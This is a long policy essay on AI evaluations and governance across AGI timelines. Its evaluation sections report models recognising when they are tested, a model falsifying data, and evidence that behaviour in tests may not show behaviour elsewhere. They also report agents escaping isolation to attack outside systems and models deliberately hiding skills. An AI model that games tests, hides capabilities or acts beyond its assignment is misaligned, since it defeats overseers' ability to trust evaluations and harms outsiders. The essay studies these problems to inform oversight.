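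In that study, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, and compared the results with what people had achieved for the same money. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people needed about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, an estimate METR called very uncertain. The best two models achieved improvements of 1% and 1.5%, and two others made no real progress. Because a test like this gives a graded score instead of a pass or fail, it may stay useful for longer.

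In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its time-horizon measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities were getting harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). AI systems can therefore make tests obsolete much faster than they can design new ones, and designing them still depends on experienced people.

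### Models that recognise a test

A new test can also fail because the model recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 records of models taking tests from 333 records of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

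This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they then behave differently. The results also depend on small choices in the method. About 11% of the variation in the models' judgements of real use came from which model had produced the record, because real conversations with Claude looked more natural to every model.

Evidence from GPT-6 Astra is more direct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation that looked for deception and sabotage before the model's release. At the second-highest reasoning setting, 41.1% of samples of Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

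In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour from a model so aware of being tested are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, although a difference this large would normally be strong evidence of improvement. Apollo also had only three days for its tests.

Counting how often models write that they are being tested may soon become less reliable. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of medium length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model with as much control as Astra could notice a test without writing that down. Evaluators can look for signs of this awareness in a model's internal activity, but only if the company gives them access.

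When a model recognises that it is being tested, behavioural tests lose more value than capability tests. Good behaviour in a test becomes weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. In a capability test, the model can hide a skill by deliberately doing badly, but it can't fake a skill it lacks without cheating. If evaluators check for cheating, success on a dangerous task remains good evidence of the capability. Recognition therefore mainly raises the miss rate of capability tests, and misses cause the largest loss in the worked example.

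Evaluators are trying to make tests more realistic, and AISI calls models' recognition of tests a key problem for evaluations in general. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, keeping the earlier conversation, letting Astra produce the next turn and simulating the tools Astra tried to use. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these cases, far less often than in Apollo's tests, although the two teams gave it different tasks. When another model had to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

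This method also loses its value more slowly, because staff keep producing new tasks. But only the company has those records, so outsiders need its help to run the same test.

### What outlasts the test set

Test questions lose their value quickly, but other things an evaluation budget pays for keep theirs much longer: staff who know how to write new questions, secure facilities, agreements that give evaluators access to unreleased models, and general methods.

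Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, is a good example of a durable method because it has stayed useful while the tests people run on it have changed. METR moved its tests to Inspect in January 2026, and EvalDetectBench works with any evaluation written for Inspect. AISI also used a version of it to test Astra.

AISI is the largest public investment in this kind of capacity. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. It tests leading models before release, informs officials in Britain and allied countries, and funds outside research. According to an opinion piece in Mint, it is the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI and received £240 million from the government in 2025.

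Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Congress set aside $10 million for it in the 2026 budget, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11 million and reports a request for $28 million in 2027. IFP, an American think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million. On any of these figures, CAISI has far less money than AISI, although most of the leading AI companies are American. With the requested $28 million, it would lead American testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, study advanced Chinese models and assess AI progress. Congress had not finished its budget when NIST presented these plans in June.

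Sarma and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation instead of searching for one definitive test. They suggest tests that get new questions every month, tests that a computer generates as the model takes them, and secret question sets under strict control. They want governments and charities to fund this work outside the leading AI companies. They say RAND is among the organisations already doing some of it, so RAND could benefit from the recommendation, but the record of 2026 supports their advice.

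Continuous evaluation has to be funded every year, so its total cost depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives in 2050, AISI will have spent about £1.6 billion by then at its present budget. That money will have paid for testing every generation of models people used before AGI, including for their ability to help hackers. Evaluation matters least if AI progress stalls, but in that case existing tests would stop going out of date and the government could cut the budget.

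A new institution is less useful if AGI arrives in the next two or three years. A funder worried about that scenario should probably expand organisations that already have specialists and access to models. On the middle timeline, the leading companies may no longer be the ones that evaluators have agreements with. The evaluators' staff would still be valuable, but they might have to negotiate access again, perhaps with companies in another country.

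### When a test changed a decision

In 2026 OpenAI's assessment of Astra's hacking ability changed how it handled the model. OpenAI's safety policy has a "Critical" level for a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. When OpenAI decided Astra might reach this level, it encrypted copies of the model, tightened access to them and extended its monitoring. Staff could stop any suspicious activity. OpenAI also paused work that did not meet the new requirements and added tests that a model had to pass before employees could use it. It later confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and released the model in September with further safeguards against misuse.

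The assessment led to only some of OpenAI's precautions, because the company had already introduced strict controls after a serious accident in July. But the additional safeguards followed directly from the assessment. OpenAI also acted before it was certain, which is the right choice when a missed danger does much more harm than a safeguard.

The tests of Astra's behaviour had a less obvious effect. OpenAI released the model even though Apollo had doubts about its own results. OpenAI relied partly on its replay of staff tasks, in which Astra received 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its report to stress that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings.

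### What evaluations cost

The accident in July happened during an evaluation. Hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated attacked Hugging Face's systems, AFP reported. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. To find out how well a model can hack, evaluators need to give it realistic tools and difficult targets, and under those conditions a mistake in the setup can harm outsiders.

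AISI then built a simulation of this kind of accident, with no connection to real systems. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Clearer instructions are easy to write and helped a great deal, but they did not remove the need for proper isolation. Astra also often considered whether the setting was simulated, so AISI isn't sure how it would behave in a real one.

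When valuing a test, a funder should subtract the expected harm from accidents. In the worked example, a test that misses a quarter of dangerous cases is worth 3.5 units. If running it has a 2% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 2 units and the test is worth only 1.5. The cost of evaluation therefore includes secure test facilities.

Another drawback is that evaluators depend on developers, who control the models and often the conditions of the test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days and used five tasks. Its usual time-horizon measurement takes at least one to two weeks, so this left little time to investigate anything strange. METR received no payment and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic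 could then review and edit. METR disclosed these terms, but readers can't tell what the companies changed.

Companies can influence public tests as well. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only when OpenAI announced a new model's score. Meta submitted a specially adjusted version of its Llama 4 model to a public ranking. Sarma and colleagues describe both cases and call for clearer disclosure of who funds a test. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on developers' money, but evaluators would still need permission to test unreleased models unless a law required companies to give access.

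The most serious risk may be false comfort. The worked example assumed that the company knew how often its test failed. Suppose instead that the company believes the test is perfect, but the test misses half of the dangerous cases. The company will skip the safeguard whenever a model passes, and its expected cost will be 11, compared with 10 without the test. If the test misses three-quarters of the dangerous cases, the expected cost rises to 15.5. A bad test can therefore do more harm than no test, because the company gives up a safeguard it would otherwise have bought.

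Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar objection to proposals that would let companies continue only after passing safety checks. She likes the idea, because a company that could prove its model safe would hardly be delayed. But she thinks current tests are not good enough to prove this, and Astra's results did not reassure her. Her objection applies more strongly to tests of behaviour than to capability tests, which did show that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

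Evaluators could reduce the problem by measuring how often they miss hidden skills. They could train several models to have a particular skill and conceal it, mix them with ordinary models, and ask a separate team to find them. If the team missed four out of ten of the models hiding the skill, the test would be close to worthless in the 20% example. The real miss rate could be higher or lower, because a model that learned on its own to hide a skill might hide it differently. Until evaluators have such figures, companies should add safeguards when a model shows a dangerous capability, but they should be slow to remove them when a later model passes.

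## Which governance work is useful on any timeline?

When a test shows that an AI model is dangerous, the company that built it can add safeguards. But only a government can require every company to do the same, and few governments employ people who can judge when that is necessary. Between March 2025 and August 2026, four research organisations and a co-founder of Anthropic published lists of measures that governments could take without knowing how soon AGI would arrive.

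### Which policies depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much their value depends on when AGI arrives. A few are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a kind of AI that nobody uses today. For a government, these are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking AI progress, and forums where countries can coordinate.

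Other policies suit only some timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI comes early, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it comes late. Sarma and colleagues want governments that choose such policies to be open about the date they are assuming and to reconsider as evidence comes in.

Sarma and colleagues would let other policies wait for evidence, but even these need preparation. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet, so officials who want to respond at that point need access to models before release. A government can wait for signs of job losses before deciding how much to help workers, but only if it has already set up a way to deliver that help. Better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years to legislate and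 set up.

### The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "pace" automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded in August with a report for the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress), *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* They found fairly good evidence that AI was automating more and more research, but were much less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be.

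They proposed an if-then rule for pacing. The government would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power from that research into safety work, or into products that spread existing AI more widely. Under this rule, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

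The 23 recommendations are preparations for such a rule. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post that summarises the report, Fist and colleagues explain that every measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
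- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory body that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

The third criterion is close to the usual definition of a no-regret measure. But none of the five covers whether a measure would reduce the danger, or whether the same money and staff could do more elsewhere. For example, a government leaflet that had no effect on safety would meet all five. Fist and colleagues argue separately that their measures are useful, so the criteria screen out harmful policies but can't show which of the rest to fund first.

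| Area | Number of measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies publish how far AI has automated their research |
| Government capacity | 3 | The testing agency CAISI gets at least $84 million a year |
| Risk management | 1 | CAISI writes guidelines for periods of very rapid progress |
| Verification | 6 | Government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre |
| Resilience | 2 | Agencies invest in defences against cyberattacks |
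| Competition with China | 7 | Tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Diplomacy | 2 | The United States and China write joint guidelines |

The proposal for CAISI comes closest to being low-regret. It would give the agency three times the $28 million requested for 2027, and more than five times its 2026 budget, whichever published figure is used for that budget. That funding would equal about 0.03% of private investment in American AI in 2025. The extra testing would not slow any company down, and even if automated research proved harmless, officials could use the results when buying AI or studying Chinese models. Specialists are the scarce resource, because AI companies can pay them far more than CAISI can.

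The transparency proposals also do well. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish technical findings about AI progress voluntarily, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it described how it had built GPT-3. They want the law to require disclosure only of information about risk: how companies manage it, what incidents have occurred, and what values they train their models to follow. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers.

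Two bills in Congress would do part of this. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would also cover models that a company never releases. A legal duty fits the fourth criterion better than voluntary disclosure, because a company that voluntarily admits to an accident gets bad publicity that a more secretive rival avoids.

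Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment are much harder to call low-regret. They might preserve an American lead that companies could use for safety work. But in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Nick Marsh is not confident that such controls help. They delay Chinese chipmaking at first but also push China to develop its own equipment industry, which could matter more in the long run. A stronger American position could also make an agreement with China more or less likely, depending on which country wants one more.

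Suppose, using invented figures, that tighter controls gain 5 units if the first effect is larger and lose 5 if the second is. The maximum regret is then 5 whether the government tightens the controls or leaves them unchanged. Neither choice is low-regret, although both cost the government very little. The same problem may affect other measures in the competition group, the largest of the seven groups.

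### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, offer a more general argument for this kind of preparation. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, and they think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well. Their case depends on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years.
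2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how society can best get the benefits and limit the risks.
3. A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

Most of their measures give governments information or people. They want companies to report sensitive findings to a federal agency and publish the rest. They would protect employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law, as a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would. They also want more testing, stronger security against model theft, and easier hiring, including a reserve of private experts the government could call on in an emergency.

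Reporting would be a small burden for companies. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures to the Department of Commerce. According to Winter and Bullock, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

They would postpone requiring companies to obtain a licence before building a model, and writing detailed rules for risks that nobody yet understands. They would also have Congress decide what federal rule should replace state AI laws before overriding them. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use these against its opponents.

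Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify governments spending "an almost unlimited amount of money" on these preparations. This is the asymmetry argument again, and it sets no limit on spending.

The fourth assumption is the strongest reason to start now, but it also limits what the strategy can achieve. If capacity takes five years to build and AGI arrives in two, most of it will come too late. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation might no longer be enough if dangerous AI were imminent, and that their measures would be mostly redundant if progress stalled, so their strategy fits best if AGI arrives between those extremes.

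A new institution may also lose its value for political reasons. A reader commenting on a shorter version of the argument by Bullock (2026) pointed to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and doubted that an agency could keep expert staff under those conditions. A funder who wants capacity to survive a change of government could fund some of it at universities and independent testing organisations.

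### Rules that wait for a trigger

Winter and Bullock also like rules that take effect only when something specific happens. IFP would pace AI research the same way. The condition is hard to choose. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1, one of the best reasoning systems of the time. Legislators would have needed a new law to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update it, although voters have less control over agencies than over legislatures.

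Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers but warn against treating them as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about their importance once a system has crossed them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. A trigger that only requires officials to reconsider a policy can avoid most of these problems, but it also lets them put off a decision indefinitely.

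Mengesha suggests a way to discourage empty promises in the proposed registry of response plans. A company or agency that filed a plan could put up a bond, and lose the money if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. A company with a good plan could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power. But companies might choose triggers they never expected to reach.

The rule proposed by the Institute for Progress (IFP) also has to be ready in time. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all of their research and development by 2028, while a simple METR model predicts that AI will do more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. The report proposes no thresholds, so the government would have to choose them, find a way to measure whether a company has crossed one, and create the incentives. It has a year or two to do this if the company leaders are right,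 or a much more realistic five years or so if the METR model is right.

### What the lists have in common

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, brought together about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025 to discuss AGI. They disagreed about when it would arrive and whether the term was useful, but the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports "strong convergence" on the importance of no-regrets actions. Several speakers wanted agencies to plan for accidents and misuse and to practise their responses in war games, so that officials would have some experience before a crisis. Participants were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project" for AI, since private companies do most of the research.

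The report lists six policy options, including a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The federation's staff drew up the options after the discussion, and the participants did not individually endorse them. The participants therefore agreed on the idea of no-regrets action more than on any particular policy.

Six months earlier, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published a shorter list in issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025). He named four things he had supported because they would help on both short and long timelines: independent testing of AI, government monitoring of its economic effects, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at AI companies.

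| Measure | Sarma and colleagues | Institute for Progress | Winter and Bullock | Federation of American Scientists | Clark | Rough lead time | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of AI models by governments or independent groups | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Months to expand a team, years to build one | Taxpayers, donors |
| Expert staff in government | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | One to three years | Taxpayers |
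| Reports from AI companies on risks or incidents | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | Weeks if voluntary, a year or more by law | AI companies |
| International coordination | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | Years | Taxpayers |
| Security against theft of models | – | yes | yes | – | yes | Months for guidelines, years for strong protection | AI companies, taxpayers |
| Contingency plans or war games | yes | – | – | yes | – | Weeks to months | Taxpayers |
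| Chip factories, electricity or data centres | yes | yes | – | – | yes | Several years | Investors, electricity customers, taxpayers |

Testing appears on every list, and three other measures appear on four of them. The lists are not independent, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, RAND experts took part in the federation's event, and anyone listing uncontroversial measures will leave out those that other people oppose.

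The last row of the table is low-regret only for people who welcome faster AI development, because more chips and electricity speed it up. Clark's company, Anthropic, also needs a great deal of both, so it would gain from this item regardless of the item's effect on safety.

### Measures that constrain nobody

For each of these proposals, it is useful to ask what an AI company would have to change as soon as a government adopted it. War games and expert staff would require no changes. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act essentially require leading companies to produce safety documents similar to those they were already publishing. These laws have some value because they stop a company from quietly abandoning the practice, but they place little burden on companies because they require little change.

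Stricter security policies could disrupt AI companies more. IFP wants agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting models and try them out in a government facility. Winter and Bullock would go further and make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts. The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks Congress could require companies to fix their security before they continue training more powerful models. All three proposals aim to prevent theft. Wiblin's would do the most to prevent one next year, but it is also the only one that could stop a company's main work.

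Cheap measures can still be valuable because they make later action possible. Their value then depends on whether anyone takes that action:

value = chance of danger × chance that officials see it in time × chance that they act × net harm prevented − cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that a danger has a 20% chance of arising and that timely action would prevent $10 billion of harm, net of the action's own cost. A reporting system that costs $500 million over its life gives officials a 50% chance of seeing the danger in time. The system breaks even if officials have a 50% chance of acting on the warning. If that chance is 80%, the expected benefit is $800 million, but if it is 20%, the benefit is only $200 million, which is less than the system costs.

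Someone who supports reporting rules because they are harmless, but would oppose any later restriction, is supporting a system that may not be worth its cost. The cost of the later restriction should also be counted, even though it isn't in the reporting office's budget.

Mengesha explains why the cheap measures are so much easier to adopt. Everyone benefits from being ready for an accident, but the costs fall on the companies that must slow down or keep staff on standby. Those companies have strong reasons to resist, while everyone else has little reason to push back. A government that adopts only measures nobody resists will therefore have many ways to detect a danger but few to stop it.

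At the other extreme is a plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026), under which the major powers would agree to a "verified slowdown" that spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Such an agreement would sacrifice a great deal if AI turned out to be safe, so it is not a low-regret measure. But if the danger is as serious as the plan assumes, a government would most regret having adopted only low-regret measures.

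### What would be ready if AGI came early

Most of these measures would be late if AGI arrived within two or three years. Sarma and colleagues write that on the shortest timelines most of their own research priorities "will not matter". They still recommend starting immediately with whatever governments can do quickly.

Clark had the same worry in March 2025. He feared that powerful AI might arrive at the end of 2026 or in 2027, and said his four measures would "almost certainly not" be enough if it did. He was reluctant to use bolder tactics, such as dramatic public demonstrations of how criminals could misuse AI, because these might turn out to be false alarms or inspire the misuse. He was still interested in preparation in August 2026, when he wrote in *Import AI 468* that IFP's recommendations would give governments more options as AI advanced (Clark, 2026).

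Some measures may also do harm once events unfold. Marsh argues that many attractive proposals become confusing when someone traces their effects step by step through a scenario. For example, a data centre secure enough to keep out foreign intelligence services would make model theft much less likely. But outsiders learn something about AI progress from leaks and poor security, so a company working there might automate its research without anyone outside noticing. Better security could also encourage the company to race ahead, since it would no longer expect rivals to steal the result.

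Marsh is comfortable with only a few specific proposals. He would create a joint committee of Congress on AGI, perhaps limited to two years, with the power to summon company leaders and demand confidential information. He would also start a registry of advanced AI chips and their owners, and develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. The United States and China could then each check whether the other was keeping an agreement. Without such equipment, inspectors might have to switch a data centre off, and companies would fight hard to keep their main source of income.

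The committee could begin work soon after Congress approved it. The equipment would take much longer, since somebody has to design it and Marsh thinks an agency would need a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. He wants to begin early because the number of chips to count grows every year and China is learning to make its own.

Marsh's test is good, but its result depends on the scenario. He expects that companies racing without government oversight would very probably lose control of superintelligent AI. A reader who expects slower progress would test the same proposals against a different scenario, and might find that secure data centres have only benefits. Tracing a measure through early, middle and late arrival of AI, with both a cooperative and a hostile China, would be a fairer test of whether it is low-regret.

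### What governments had adopted by December 2026

Governments have mostly adopted the measures that require little of companies. SB 53 is law in California, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. Companies that follow the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act must document how they manage risks and sometimes send the documents to a regulator. EU whistleblower protection was due to cover violations of the Act from August 2026. Through its AI Security Institute, Britain has paid for testing on a larger scale than anyone else.

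The US federal government has done much less. It abandoned the Biden administration's reporting rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Incident Reporting Act and Grassley's whistleblower bill do not appear to have become law by December 2026. There is also no sign that CAISI has received anything close to $84 million. The clearest progress was in diplomacy. In September the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, Reuters reported. These give IFP's proposed joint guidelines a starting point, but they are still far from an agreement that either side can verify.

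The Congress elected in November could change this. Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. A bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats voting together would need four Republicans. Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

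Wiblin thinks some popular measures could attract 70 or more Senate votes. He considers stronger security for AI models and tighter export controls the most likely candidates. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and "kill switches" for dangerous systems. Congress could also put money for CAISI into a defence or spending bill, which a president finds hard to veto. It could hold hearings immediately and ask companies under oath which models they are training and which safety tests they have not published.

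These are one commentator's estimates, and he wants strong legislation. Public opinion seems to be on his side. He cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But AI was not among the top three issues in the election, and general support for safety can weaken once a bill specifies which companies must pay.

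Wiblin doesn't expect such measures to be enough. He wants companies to slow down while AI is near human level, but guesses that Congress would override a veto of a law requiring this only after an accident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. He therefore suggests drafting good legislation now, while people have time to think. A few lawyers and engineers could write such bills within months, and a single foundation could pay for the work. The bills would need revising every year or so as the technology changed. If an accident did happen, legislators who had never studied AI could then vote on a carefully prepared bill instead of one their staff had rushed to write that week.

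## When is regulation premature?

Even a bill that experts draft in calm conditions may address the wrong problem. Some of the best-informed critics of AI regulation accept that the technology could become very dangerous, but they think legislators know too little about it to write suitable rules. A bad rule is also hard to repeal, so the mistake could last a long time.

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes this case more carefully than most. He now works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In September 2025 he told Wiblin that there was an 80% to 90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years, yet he had opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he explains that he will sometimes act on a rough forecast in his private life, but wants much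 more confidence before he recommends a law that could affect millions of people.

### How an early rule can do harm

Ball worries that legislators will target the wrong danger, writing laws against AI systems that escape control when the bigger problem turns out to be the power of the companies that own them. He also gives an example of old laws that fit AI badly. Under American freedom-of-information laws, the main federal one of which dates from 1966, a question that an official puts to a chatbot may count as a public record, so young government staff use AI through their personal accounts.

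Early rules can also favour large firms. A compliance cost of $2 million a year (an invented figure) would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20% for one with $10 million. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are most concerned about "nonproliferation" policies, which limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. These include licences, export controls and bans on open models (models that anyone can download). They argue that such policies concentrate the market and leave society dependent on a few points of failure.

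The same policies can hold back defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor want software developers, for example, to use AI to find security flaws before attackers do, and they note that open models are easier for researchers to study. Ball also wants to protect open models because they might stop a few AI companies from becoming far more powerful than everyone else. He admits that he could be wrong and that open models might turn out to be terrible, but a law banning them now would be passed before anyone knew whether they were.

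Ball's main reason for caution is that regulation is "inherently path dependent". A law locks in what its drafters assumed at the time, and those assumptions often prove wrong in ways that were hard to foresee.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider a catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals speculative. They argue that nobody can give it a meaningful probability, because there are no past cases to count and no precise model to calculate from. They conclude that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Paying for research on defences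 restricts nobody, so it needs less justification than a licensing scheme.

This argument leaves room for some new laws. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, accident reporting, whistleblower protections and more technical experts in government, which they call "no regret" policies. These overlap heavily with Radical Optionality and the 23 recommendations, although those proposals reflect much greater concern about rapid progress.

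*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, clarified that the objection to early regulation is to "extraordinary" interventions. The blogger Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three features of such an intervention: it restricts activity because of harms that are only anticipated, limits the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government processes. A ban on open models would have at least the first two features, while a duty to report one's own accidents has none. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell writes that the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes.

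### What waiting can cost

Astronomers could wait to act on the asteroid because the possible impact was seven years away and they knew that more observations would settle the question before then. The asteroid is a poor guide to AI in this respect, because the uncertainty about AGI may not be resolved in time. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on its probability.

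In an open letter opposing SB 1047, Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter as an example of opposing a bill because nobody has yet observed the harm. This standard would delay regulation until a mass-casualty event had happened. It is more sensible to wait for evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, which can come earlier, as it did with GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills.

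Ball waited for evidence of this kind. In 2024 he said publicly that he would change his position if models learned to reflect on their own reasoning and correct it. OpenAI released o1, which could do this, on 12 September 2024. After a few weeks of experiments, Ball decided it was the breakthrough he had described, and a year later he supported SB 53, the successor to SB 1047.

Even so, SB 53 did not take effect until 1 January 2026, almost 16 months after the release of o1. At the recent rate of doubling every four months, AI systems' time horizons would grow about 15-fold in that time. A government that waits for evidence therefore needs that evidence more than a year before the danger arrives, unless it has already passed a law that it can activate quickly.

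A reader of Ball's essay made a related objection. Ball expects AI politics to become coarser and more populist, so legislators who wait may learn which rules are sensible just as those rules become harder to pass.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about time because they expect slow change. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan said the effects of AI would take decades because many obstacles stand between a capable system and its use across the economy. If he is right, their advice is good. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects do not make AI similar to earlier technologies, though its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons.

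The events of 2026 only partly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They argued that a system would have to behave well in minor tasks before anyone let it make important decisions. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were only taking a test, and nobody had given them an important decision to make. However, OpenAI found the problem and tightened its controls, which is roughly how they expect engineers to deal with failures.

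### A two-period example

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI risk is real, and everyone learns the truth after the first of two periods. A rule costs 5 units a period and prevents all the harm. Without it, a real risk does 30 units of harm a period. (All the figures are invented.)

| Policy | Loss if the risk is real | Loss if it is not | Expected loss at 30% | Expected loss at 10% |
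|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, then add a rule if needed | 35 | 0 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Rule now that expires unless renewed | 10 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Wait, without the capacity to act later | 60 | 0 | 18 | 6 |

If the risk has a 30% probability, the expiring rule is best. Its expected loss is 3.5 units lower than the permanent rule's, which is the value of being able to drop the rule. Waiting is best at 10%, and it is equal to the expiring rule at one in six, so people who disagree about the probability can reasonably disagree about whether a rule is premature. A planner who used minimax regret would choose the expiring rule without needing any probabilities, because its largest regret is 5 units, compared with 10 for the permanent rule and 25 for waiting.

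The case for early rules weakens if the example runs for longer. Over ten periods, if the truth still emerges after the first, a permanent rule costs 50 units at a 30% risk, waiting costs 22.5 and the expiring rule costs 18.5. But politicians may keep renewing a rule that has proved useless. Waiting becomes the better choice if the chance of their doing so for all nine remaining periods is more than about 13%. An expiry date therefore helps only if legislators are prepared to let the rule lapse.

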